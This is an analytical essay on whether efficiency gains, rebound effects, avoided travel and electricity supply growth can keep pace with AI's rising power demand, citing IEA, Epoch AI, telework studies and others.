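Optimists expect efficiency gains in software and chips, like the one from the H100 to the GB300, to keep AI's electricity use manageable even if agents become common. These gains have been very large for any fixed task, but AI's total power draw has roughly doubled each year over the same period.

### Chips

The energy efficiency of leading accelerators has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Google reports a similar pace for whole data centres. According to Elsworth and colleagues, its sites deliver more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, a gain of about 43% a year.

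These figures describe arithmetic, but memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates text. Epoch AI found that bandwidth doubles every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for computing speed, so text generation could improve more slowly than arithmetic.

The size of the efficiency gain also depends heavily on how it is measured. Oviedo and colleagues report that a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, generated 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens a second as an H100 in a standard industry test. The Blackwell chip's calculations per watt, in the same number format, were only 47% to 82% higher. Part of the extra speed came from drawing more power.

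### Google's 33-fold fall

Software has brought much faster gains. The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Together these make a factor of about 32, so newer chips explain almost none of the drop.

Several techniques probably account for the factor of 23. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, which is how Google makes its Gemini Flash models. Small models can also process bigger batches without slowing down too much. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model only checks them.

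Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh for Google's median prompt in May 2024. That is more than twice de Vries's old estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT, which was itself too high. Google therefore seems to have started out very inefficient, and a company already running efficient models could not expect as large a fall.

Google's way of calculating its median can also exaggerate the change in energy use per prompt. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.24 Wh. If the small model handles 49% of prompts, the middle prompt goes to the large model, so the median is 8 Wh. If the small model's share rises to 51%, the median falls 33-fold to 0.24 Wh, but the average falls by only 4%.

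Google's real case is unlikely to be this extreme, since it has certainly made its models more efficient. But without the average, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from moving prompts to smaller models. The median would also stay the same if the heaviest prompts used ten times as much energy.

### The gains still available

Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much efficiency providers could gain from techniques that are already in use or close to it. Their baseline was large models running on H100 servers with ordinary batching.

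| Source of the gain | Estimated range | Cautious combination | Optimistic combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 2.5 | 4 |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 1.5 | 2 |
| All together | | about 8 | 20 |

Multiplying the top of each range would give a 125-fold gain, but the techniques overlap, so Oviedo and colleagues estimated 8- to 20-fold. The serving gains come partly from routing easy questions to small models, and partly from using separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, so operators can tune each group for its job. Data centres full of GB300s already have much of the gain from chips.

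A modest efficiency gain could offset a good deal of extra use. A billion queries a day, a tenth of them long reasoning queries, would use 1.7 GWh. An efficiency gain of 1.5 to 3 times would cut that to 0.8 GWh, close to what a billion ordinary queries would use without the gain. However, this calculation keeps the number of queries at a billion and leaves out the long contexts and tool calls that make agents use so much energy.

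### Lovins's case against the forecasts

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the physicist Amory Lovins (2025) argues that forecasts of AI's electricity demand could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unnecessary construction. Power stations take 20 to 30 years to pay back their cost, while the energy needed for each AI answer may fall by 75% a year. Unless use grows fast enough to offset this for decades, the owners could lose their customers long before they recover their money.

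Forecasts of computing's electricity use have been much too high before. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would come to need half the country's electricity. Companies built hundreds of power plants that turned out not to be needed, and investors lost money. Oviedo and colleagues put the actual peak for data centres at around 2% of the grid. They also cite a 2015 projection that data centres would use 8,000 TWh a year by 2030. Newer estimates for 2030 are 600 to 800 TWh.

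The 75% figure is much less solid than the history. Lovins takes it from a 1999 estimate by the computer scientist Bill Joy that the number of AI problems solved per joule might rise a trillionfold by about 2035. Lovins reckons that roughly a millionfold of this was still to come in 2025, which works out to a factor of four a year for ten years. The figure therefore rests on a guess at what is possible rather than on measured gains. He also quotes a claim that running certain language models had become 100,000 times more efficient in a decade, or about 3.2 times a year, but it comes from a manager at Nvidia, which sells the chips.

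The growth in AI's power use since he wrote is evidence against his view. He put AI's average power use in 2023 at 3.3 GW worldwide. By mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, it was tens of gigawatts, at least six times as much. The two figures may not cover exactly the same machines, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

### Why total power keeps rising

Chip efficiency improves by about 40% a year, but Epoch AI found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. This implies that their power use grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the largest power capacity at a single data centre now doubles every ten months. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the biggest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, compared with 1.2 GW for the whole Abilene site.

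Ostrovsky explains that running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, but companies build much larger models, which can do more and attract more customers. Those customers also send longer requests. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many companies, and found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. Most of the growth in prompts came from programming, which rose from 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.

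Total use on the same marketplace has grown even faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that it rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. That is about 35-fold growth a year, enough to cancel Google's 33-fold saving. This rate overstates the growth of AI as a whole, because OpenRouter was tiny in 2024 and has gained customers from elsewhere. Many of the newer tokens are also probably cache reads, which use little energy.

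Efficiency gains have offset most of the growth in computing before. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a period in which data centres' workload rose by 340% but their energy use by only 20% to 70%, so each unit of work needed about a third as much energy as before. But Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that companies achieved much of this by moving work from inefficient computer rooms to large, modern data centres. AI companies have used such sites from the start, so they can't make that saving again. Google's data centres have a PUE of 1.09, meaning that overhead such as cooling adds 9% to the energy the computing equipment uses, so eliminating all overhead would save only 8%.

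### The rebound effect and the Jevons paradox

Efficiency can cause some of the growth in use. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because steam power became cheaper and people found new uses for it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to computing. The effect occurs only when demand is elastic, meaning that people buy a lot more when the price falls.

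Economists measure the rebound effect as the percentage of the expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose a chatbot service uses 100 MWh a day and new software halves the energy per answer. If people ask the same number of questions, the service uses 50 MWh and there is no rebound. If they ask 50% more, it uses 75 MWh, and the rebound is 50%. If they ask twice as many, the saving disappears. If they ask three times as many, the service uses 150 MWh, more than before the improvement. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox.

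In most of the economy, growing use cancels only part of the energy saved by efficiency, an effect called rebound. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector became 5% more efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 30% and then 50%. A similar study of Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%, so efficiency still saved a little energy there.

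Several researchers think AI is different. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that the debate about AI and the climate has focused too much on direct effects, such as data centres' energy and water use, and neglected indirect ones, such as efficiency gains leading to more use. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of Meta, whose researchers reported in 2022 that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses.

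Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the "Jevons paradox in action" in the market for tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. But spending doesn't measure electricity use, and it could have doubled because the models improved or more companies began using them, rather than because prices fell.

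### Telling a rebound from other growth

A rebound is use that would not have happened at the old cost. To separate it from other growth, researchers would need a cost reduction that left the model unchanged and reached only some customers. If those customers' use, counted across all suppliers, rose by a larger factor than the cost per token fell, and the increase lasted, efficiency would have increased energy use. If everyone else's use rose just as much, the growth would have happened anyway.

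Nobody has run that experiment, but *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It sets out the condition for a Jevons paradox in terms of price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The total resources used are the cost per token times the number of tokens sold. If prices follow costs, that total rises after a fall in cost only if the elasticity is above 1.

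Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand for AI using open models that several companies sell on OpenRouter at different prices. They compared sellers of the same model on the same day to remove differences in quality. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. Much of this increase must come from customers switching sellers, which adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower. They conclude that there is probably no Jevons paradox in the short run, but leave the long run open because companies may take years to build cheaper AI into their work.

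A price cut in 2026 gave a similar result. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI heavily discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, but not the third, Sol. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models, so the discounts mainly moved existing work to OpenAI rather than causing a large rebound in total use.

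Neither test can detect people moving to more demanding models, which may be the most important response. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid stayed at around $1 per million input tokens through 2025, because they kept moving to better models. If energy roughly follows price, these customers' energy use per token barely fell, and their electricity use grew nearly as fast as their token use.

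Long-term growth on this scale probably includes a large rebound, since few people could have afforded agents that read millions of tokens per task at 2023 prices. The size of that rebound matters for policy. Better chips and software save electricity compared with a world without them if most of the growth would have happened anyway, but they may not if cheaper AI caused most of it.

### The gain needed for everyone to have an H100's work

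Efficiency gains reduce the energy needed for a given task, but not the power a chip draws, which doubled from the H100 to the GB300. People save energy only if they use AI for the same amount of work as before and share the newer chip with others.

Suppose everyone in the world had the computing of one H100 running at full load day and night, and all of it together could use only 10% of the world's present electricity. Each person would have about 44 W. An H100 needs 1,500 W all-in, so efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold for the same work, which is about five doublings. At one doubling every two years from the H100's launch in 2022, that would take until about 2032.

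If each two-year generation instead improves calculations per watt by 47% to 82%, as Blackwell did, the wait is 12 to 18 years. Data centres would also have to replace their older chips for everyone to benefit.

Software shortens the wait, even without new chips. In Oviedo and colleagues' cautious combination, better models and serving software together give a 5-fold gain, and in the optimistic one a 10-fold gain. OpenAI reports that rewriting low-level code helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. The table counts each software gain once, on top of the trend in chips, and also shows the wait if people want ten times as much work.

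| Source of the gains | An H100's work for everyone (34-fold) | Ten times that work (340-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, doubling every two years | 10 years | 17 years |
| Chips, plus a 5-fold gain from software | 5.5 years | 12 years |
| Chips, plus a 10-fold gain from software | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| Lovins's 4-fold gain every year | 2.5 years | 4 years |

If each person wants ten times as much work from AI, closing the gap takes nearly seven years longer when only chips improve. The same increase exactly cancels a 10-fold gain from software. The table assumes that demand rises once and then stops. If the work each person wanted grew by 40% a year, better chips would never close the gap, and the computing power of the largest AI systems has been growing much faster than that.

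Efficiency gains have already brought some tasks within the limit of 44 W. The always-on coding agent in Artificial Analysis' benchmark used 43 W on a GB300, about 26 times less than on an H200, though Nvidia's tuning probably accounts for part of the difference. If everyone ran ten such agents, that would take 430 W per person, nearly all the electricity the world now generates.

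## Whether AI saves energy elsewhere, above all by replacing travel

AI could also offset some of its electricity use by saving energy elsewhere. For many people in rich countries, the most obvious saving would come from driving less, which may happen if an agent runs their errands, handles their meetings and lets them work remotely. A typical American petrol car uses about 1.5 kWh a mile, so avoiding even a short trip each day would save enough energy to cover a heavy agent user's electricity.

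### The miles that would pay for the AI

The daily break-even distance is the AI's daily energy use divided by the energy the car uses per mile. Hausfather's AI use takes 3 kWh a day, so he would have to avoid driving 2 miles a day in a petrol car, or 14 a week, which is one return trip to an office seven miles away. With an electric car he would have to avoid 70 miles a week.

| AI use | kWh a day | Petrol miles to avoid each day | Petrol miles, counting fuel burnt at power stations | Electric miles to avoid each day |
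|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chatbot prompts | 0.006 | 21 feet | 48 feet | just over 100 feet |
| One coding agent, always on, sharing a GB300 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Hausfather's agents | 3.0 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| An H100 to oneself, at 1.5 kW | 36 | 24 | 55 | 120 |
| A GB300 to oneself, at 2.5 kW | 60 | 40 | 91 | 200 |

The fourth column uses the factor of 2.3 for the world's present mix of power stations.

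To offset the energy used by an H100 of their own, someone would have to avoid driving 24 miles a day in a petrol car, about three quarters of the 31 miles a typical American car covers. If the fuel that power stations burn is counted too, even giving up the car would not save enough energy. The argument that AI saves energy by replacing travel therefore works for people who share chips, as nearly all users do today, but not for Brockman's dedicated GPU.

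Only miles that the person would have driven without the AI count towards the break-even. Email and video calls already let many people work from home, and someone who did so before using an agent saves no travel by adding one. Some errands also move to another vehicle, since a van still has to deliver the groceries an agent orders.

### What working from home has saved

The nearest precedent is teleworking, which means using phones and computers to work away from the office. Research on it can show how much people cut their travel when technology lets them skip a commute. It can't show whether AI agents reduce travel, because it doesn't measure AI use and nearly all the data come from before agents were common.

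*A systematic review of the energy and climate impacts of teleworking* (Hook, Court and colleagues, 2020) covers 39 studies, selected from more than 9,000 articles. Of these, 26 found that teleworking reduces energy use, five found that it increases energy use, and eight found no difference or gave no clear answer. Estimates of the change in distance driven ranged from a 20% fall to a 3.9% rise. Seven studies estimated the size of the effect on energy use and found savings of 0.01% to 15%.

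These results support teleworking less strongly than the count suggests. Nineteen of the studies looked only at commuting, and none covered commuting, other travel, homes and offices together. Studies that included more of these tended to find smaller savings. For example, one that counted only car travel to work found that teleworkers drove 8% less a month, while another that included other journeys found almost no difference in total distance. Hook and colleagues rated the methods of 14 of the 39 studies as poor.

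The savings also look small across a whole country. One American study in the review estimated that 12% of the workforce teleworked once a week and that this cut the total distance driven in private cars by 0.8%. If those workers otherwise drove about as much as everyone else, each avoided roughly 2 miles a day.

In England, though, most teleworkers travelled farther each week than people who didn't work from home. Only teleworkers who stayed at home three or more days a week travelled less, by about 7%. These findings come from *Do teleworkers travel less?* (Caldarola and Sorrell, 2022), which used the English National Travel Survey for 2005 to 2019 and allowed for differences in income, occupation and region. The data covered about 3.6 million trips by 269,000 people, according to Workplace Insight's *Research casts doubt on environmental benefits of hybrid working*.

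That group was small. In a summary of the research with the same title, Sorrell (2022) reports that 1.3% of the sample worked from home at least three days a week and 4.7% did so one or two days a week. The extra travel of those who worked from home one or two days more than cancelled the savings of those who did so more often. Households with a teleworker also travelled farther in total, perhaps because the car was free for someone else to use.

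If an American who drives 31 miles a day cut that by 7%, they would avoid 2.2 miles and save 3.3 kWh of petrol a day. That just covers the electricity Hausfather's agents use, but only about half the energy power stations need to generate it. Someone who works from home one or two days a week might save nothing.

Teleworking has become much more common since the pandemic. Shi, Sorrell and Foxon (2026), in *How can we maximize the environmental benefits of teleworking?*, analysed the travel diaries of more than 100,000 people in England from 2002 to 2023. They found that teleworkers still caused more transport emissions than other workers after the pandemic, but the gap had narrowed. Teleworkers' emissions from business trips were 66% to 87% higher than other workers' before the pandemic and about 22% higher afterwards. Their commuting emissions fell below other workers', although each journey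 to work was still 75% to 140% longer.

The newer results are less certain because the post-pandemic sample has only about 10,000 people. Shi and colleagues also leave flights out of their breakdown of travel by mode, which could matter a good deal for business trips.

### Offices, homes and extra trips

Research on American office workers finds larger savings, partly because it includes the energy used in buildings. *Climate mitigation potentials of teleworking are sensitive to changes in lifestyle* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines data from Microsoft with national surveys of travel, time use and home energy. It estimates that someone who works entirely from home has a carbon footprint 54% lower than someone who goes to the office every day. Working from home two to four days a week cuts the footprint by 11% to 29%, and one day a week by only 2%.

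Five of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which sells software for remote meetings, and the company's data are not public. The pattern still matches the English one, in which working from home only occasionally saves very little.

Much of the saving depends on what employers do with their buildings. Office energy was the largest source of emissions for people who still came in, and much of it is used no matter how many people are there. Tao and colleagues found that cutting attendance from 50% to 10% could double an on-site worker's footprint, while having workers share desks in a full building reduced it by 28%.

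Tao and colleagues found that computers, phones and networks used negligible energy, but their study covered email, messages and video calls. A laptop drawing 50 W for eight hours uses 0.4 kWh, while agents used as heavily as Hausfather's add 3 kWh a day, so a similar study of his working life would have to count the agents' energy use.

Homes use more energy when people stay in them all day. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which working from home five days a week cut transport emissions by 89%, but total emissions by only 17% on days when homes needed heating. In a German model that Hook and colleagues reviewed, commuting used 10% less energy when a tenth of the sample teleworked, but energy use in homes rose by about the same amount, and offices used nearly as much as before. An Australian study found that teleworking may not save energy for people who commute less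 than 30 km (19 miles) a day.

People who work from home still make other trips. The remote workers in Tao and colleagues' data travelled farther for purposes such as exercise, visiting friends and dropping people off, although their average trip was 37% shorter. Non-commuting travel accounted for 79% of their emissions, compared with 31% for on-site workers. *Changes and their effects on working and daily life time use allocation* (2025) cites a nationwide Japanese survey in which teleworkers went out for leisure markedly more often than other workers. An AI agent that finishes people's work early would also free time, much as skipping a commute does, and they may spend some of it driving.

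### Do teleworkers move farther away?

In England, people who worked from home at least three days a week lived an average of 4.2 miles farther from their workplace than office workers. Researchers disagree about why. Being able to work from home may lead people to move farther away, in which case teleworking causes some of the extra travel. Or people who already live far away may be keener to work from home. Without teleworking they would make the long journey every day, so comparing the two groups would understate the savings.

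Caldarola et al. tested this on the same English survey using path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how several factors affect one another. They concluded that teleworking leads people to live farther from work, rather than the reverse. *What might working from home mean for the geography of work*, a study of the region around Toronto, cites a small sample of California commuters that suggests the opposite. It also reports that fewer commutes generally outweigh the longer distance of each one.

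For AI, the English result is the more worrying of the two. If agents let people do more of their work remotely, some will move to places where they have to drive to every shop, school and doctor. The extra driving would build up over years, so a survey taken soon after people adopt agents would miss it.

### Cars that drive themselves

Automated cars can also save fuel by driving smoothly, idling less and choosing better routes. IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) cites research in which they use over 20% less fuel than conventional cars. If people shared automated cars, especially for commuting, the number of cars owned in cities could fall by 20% to 40%.

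A self-driving car that uses 20% less fuel per mile saves no fuel if it travels 25% farther, which would take the typical American car from 31 miles a day to 39. An increase of that size is plausible. Passengers can work or sleep on the way, so a long commute wastes less of their time, and taxi rides could become cheaper without a driver to pay. People who can't drive could travel alone, and the car can also make trips with nobody in it.

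The IEA says automated taxis could draw passengers away from public transport. They already operate commercially in some places. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed 4 million trips in 2024 and had 22% of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco, the same share as Lyft.

The IEA's estimates of how much energy AI could save leave out any extra travel that automated cars cause. The IEA expects these cars to have a limited effect by the mid-2030s, because few will be on the road and owners replace their cars slowly. Whether a car runs on petrol matters more than how smoothly it drives, and several carmakers are developing automated electric cars.

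An agent may make a trip unnecessary, but automated cars encourage travel by removing much of the trouble of driving. Someone who has both could easily drive more than before.

### Savings in freight, buildings and factories

The largest estimates of the energy AI could save have little to do with personal agents. The IEA calculated what would happen by 2035 if companies and households widely adopted only uses of AI that already exist, such as planning lorry routes and controlling heating. This "Widespread Adoption Case", described in the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, assumes that users overcome many of the present barriers, though it allows for regions that lack the necessary digital equipment.

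The table gives the savings in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 TWh.

| Use of energy | Saving in 2035 | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries and vans | over 1.5 EJ (4% of road freight energy) | better routes, fuller loads, smoother driving |
| Cars | nearly 1.5 EJ | mostly smoother driving |
| Buses | about 0.3 EJ | timetables that match demand |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | about 1.5 EJ | better routes and operation |
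| Buildings | over 300 TWh, or 1.1 EJ | heating and cooling controls |
| All sectors, including industry | 13.5 EJ | |

The transport savings come to over 4.5 EJ, about as much energy as 120 million cars use. Industry accounts for most of the remaining savings, roughly 8 EJ. The IEA expects savings of about 8% in light industry, such as electronics and machinery, and 2% to 6% in energy-intensive industries.

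These figures scale up results from individual projects. A Swedish municipal company cut electricity use by around 10% in more than 600 schools with an AI system that reads nearly 10,000 sensors and adjusts heating and ventilation every 15 minutes. An Indian company's campus, which was already very efficient, saved a further 7%, an office in Singapore cut its cooling energy by 23%, and a mountain hut in the Swiss Alps saved 30%. Some of these numbers come from the companies that ran the projects or sold the equipment, and companies are more likely to publicise projects that worked, so the average building would probably save less than the best examples.

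Adoption is also slow. The IEA wrote in 2025 that there was no momentum to ensure widespread use, and its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) still describes most successes as individual cases. Only a little over a quarter of the world's cars have a digital connection, and 43% of electricity meters are smart. Energy companies most often name a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier.

Saving the full 13.5 EJ a year would cut the energy that people and businesses now consume by about 3%. That is 3,750 TWh, nearly four times the 950 TWh that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Per person, it is about 52 W, close to the 54 W that Couch's agents average on a working day. It would not be enough for everyone to use agents as heavily as Hausfather does, which would take about 32 EJ a year.

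Setting this saving against personal AI use is misleading, though, because the two involve different kinds of AI. The systems that run heating or plan lorry routes are mostly small, specialised models, which typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large models behind chatbots. Giving up an agent, or keeping a GB300 busy all day, would not change the savings in Swedish schools.

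AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that growth driven by AI could add 1% to 4% to the world's energy demand in 2035. On today's consumption of about 450 EJ, that is 4.5 to 18 EJ, and the estimated saving falls entirely within that range. Energy demand would rise less than output because much of the growth would be in rich countries' services, which need relatively little energy.

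The IEA estimates that AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, nearly five times what data centres emit in its central projection. Just to offset those data centre emissions, the industrial uses would have to spread to about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry. The IEA also warns that rebound effects could cancel some of the savings, as they can in computing. For instance, if AI made oil cheaper to produce, people would burn more of it. In the IEA's illustrative calculation, a $10 fall in the price of a barrel would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit.

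### Saved petrol does not power data centres

Driving less saves oil, but data centres need electricity and hardly any power stations burn petrol, so in practice the saving would not help a grid short of generating capacity. The petrol that a typical American car burns in a day contains 48 kWh of energy. A power station burning it at one-third efficiency would generate about 16 kWh, enough to run an H100 for less than 11 hours. Driving less would still reduce emissions, which is the better reason to count the saving.

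Driving less frees electricity for other uses only if the car is electric, and electric cars use so little that the gain is small. Leaving one at home for a day saves about 9.5 kWh, enough to run an H100 for just over six hours or Hausfather's agents for three days. A driver who switches from a petrol car to an electric one must therefore avoid about five times as much travel to make up for the same AI use.

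Most people in the world have no car, so they have no driving to give up. At the IEA's figure of 4.5 EJ for 120 million cars, a billion cars use about 38 EJ a year. If all car owners stopped driving, the saving would be roughly 150 W per person on Earth, slightly more than the 125 W that Hausfather's agents use and a tenth of what an H100 needs.

Many people without cars travel on buses or trains that would run anyway. Staying at home saves them time and the fare, but almost no energy unless so many passengers stay home that the operator cuts services.

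## How fast electricity supply could grow to meet the demand

Avoided car trips mostly save petrol rather than electricity, so power stations have to supply nearly all the electricity for AI. So far AI has needed little of the world's electricity. Data centres built for AI used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW, which Our World in Data calculates was about 0.5% of the world's electricity. All data centres, including those that run email, banking and video streaming, used 485 TWh, or 1.5%.

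Those totals come from the IEA, and other counts are higher. S&P Global puts data centres' use in 2025 at about 790 TWh, over 60% more than the IEA does. Its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably explains almost two-thirds of the gap. Neither organisation publishes its method in enough detail to explain the rest.

### Forecasts for 2030

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA. Ostrovsky compares AI's power draw in mid-2026 to the peak demand of New York state.

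In the IEA's central projection, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity, including 465 TWh in AI-focused ones. AI's part would be 6.5 W per person, up from about 2 W in 2025. The total for all data centres is about 1,000 TWh in the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

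Ostrovsky gets a much higher figure by extending the present trend to the end of the decade, when AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Data centres drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 TWh, nearly twice what the IEA expects from AI-focused data centres in the whole world. At 60% of full power, they would still use 526 TWh.

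The two forecasts differ mainly in how soon growth slows. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple in five years, or grow about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. At 50% a year, it would reach nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030. The IEA expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold growth back. Its high and low scenarios for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of the central one. Ritchie says the range is narrow because data centres take years to build, so companies have already decided much of what will be running by then.

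But according to the IEA's own satellite tracking, the capacity of large AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. That is roughly a doubling every year, the same rate that Ostrovsky extrapolates. Unless the shortages slow this growth soon, the IEA's figure looks more like a low estimate than a middle one.

### Years of growth for each kind of use

The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that the world's electricity use will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. The agency expects use to rise by an average of roughly 1,100 TWh a year through 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Meeting that growth would require an extra 126 GW of average output each year. The largest annual rise so far was about 1,500 TWh, or 170 GW, in 2021, when economies were recovering from the pandemic.

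The table shows how long it would take to supply everyone in the world with different amounts of AI if all the growth in electricity supply went to AI.

| What each person has | Average power | Electricity a year | Time at 1,100 TWh a year | Time at 1,500 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chatbot prompts a day | 2.1 GW | 18 TWh | 6 days | 4 days |
| One coding agent, always on, sharing a GB300 | 360 GW | 3,100 TWh | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
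| Agents used as heavily as Hausfather's | 1,025 GW | 9,000 TWh | 8 years | 6 years |
| An H100 to themselves, at 1.5 kW | 12,300 GW | 108,000 TWh | 98 years | 72 years |
| A GB300 to themselves, at 2.5 kW | 20,500 GW | 180,000 TWh | 163 years | 120 years |

Less than a week's growth in electricity supply would power chatbots for everyone. Powering a dedicated H100 for everyone would take 72 years of growth, even if every year matched the record increase. These times are somewhat overestimated, because a growing system can add more each year. If supply grew by 3.6% a year, the rate the IEA expects to 2030, and AI used the whole increase, there would be enough to power an H100 for everyone after about 42 years.

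AI accounts for only a small part of the growth in electricity demand. Ritchie reports that the IEA expects data centres of all kinds to make up about 9% of the increase to 2030. Factories, electric cars and air conditioners will take most of the rest.

The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use about 62 TWh more electricity each year than the year before. If all the added electricity ran agents for people who use 3 kWh a day, as Hausfather does, it could supply 57 million more of them every year, or about 280 million by 2030. Training and other uses would reduce that number, and more efficient chips would raise it. The official forecasts therefore leave room for heavy use by a few hundred million people, but not by everyone.

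### Solar, gas and slack in the grid

Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up. US generation hardly grew for decades because demand hardly grew, and the price of electricity, adjusted for inflation, has been roughly flat since the early 2000s. Companies that can afford AI chips can usually afford the power to run them. They can also build quickly when they have to. For example, xAI opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines.

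Casey Handmer, a former NASA engineer whose company develops ways to turn electricity into fuel, expects gas power to run short and solar power to take over. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *China is killing the US on energy*, he said that buyers had already claimed all the gas turbines manufacturers could make before about 2030. He added that a manufacturer that borrows to expand has to wait three to five years for the extra output, then sell turbines for another 20 years against solar panels that keep getting cheaper.

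Solar panels are much easier to make. Handmer says their cost falls by 43% each time the total number produced doubles, although the usual long-run estimate is about 20%. He imagines data centres in empty parts of Texas, surrounded by tens of thousands of acres of panels, with batteries to run them overnight and a fibre-optic cable as their only link to the outside world. The solar field would have to be large enough for the worst days of winter, so on most other days it would have power to spare for nearby towns.

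The world has enough solar panels to meet AI's growing demand. Solar output is growing by about 600 TWh a year, according to the IEA, nearly ten times the yearly increase it projects for AI-focused data centres. Handmer also predicted that most new data centres breaking ground by 2027 would run mainly on solar power, but Ostrovsky estimates that the share of data centres' energy from fossil fuels and other non-renewable sources rose from 60% in 2020 to about 65% in 2026. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. It expects renewables to dominate only in the European Union, at about 70%.

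Patel objected that the people spending the money choose gas, and Handmer replied that they had not yet run out of turbines. Turbines may soon run short. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and that a site generating its own electricity from gas needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that developers have started work on only about a fifth of the planned American projects of this kind. The agency expects such projects to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, which is at most about a quarter of Ostrovsky's 100 GW.

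The existing grid could supply more electricity, because utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could take on 76 GW of data centres if they cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those peaks. For each site, that is equivalent to losing 22 hours a year at full power. At $10 to $12 billion a year for a gigawatt of data centre, the lost time would cost about $25 to $30 million per gigawatt each year, which is cheap compared with waiting years for a new power station. Partial shutdowns are technically difficult, since training in particular needs steady power, and Ostrovsky notes that companies would already be doing this if it were easy.

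### Queues, prices and voters

Most developers would rather connect to the grid than generate their own power, but connections are slow. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide, and estimates that reforms could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect. For comparison, the world's power stations produce an average of 3,630 GW. The queue overstates the shortage because developers will never build some of the projects, and data centres often ask for a larger connection than they need at first.

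The strain is worst where data centres cluster. Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regions, and data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, according to Our World in Data. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports the IEA's finding that planned projects in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. Fewer than 100 large AI sites account for 50 GW of demand, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak.

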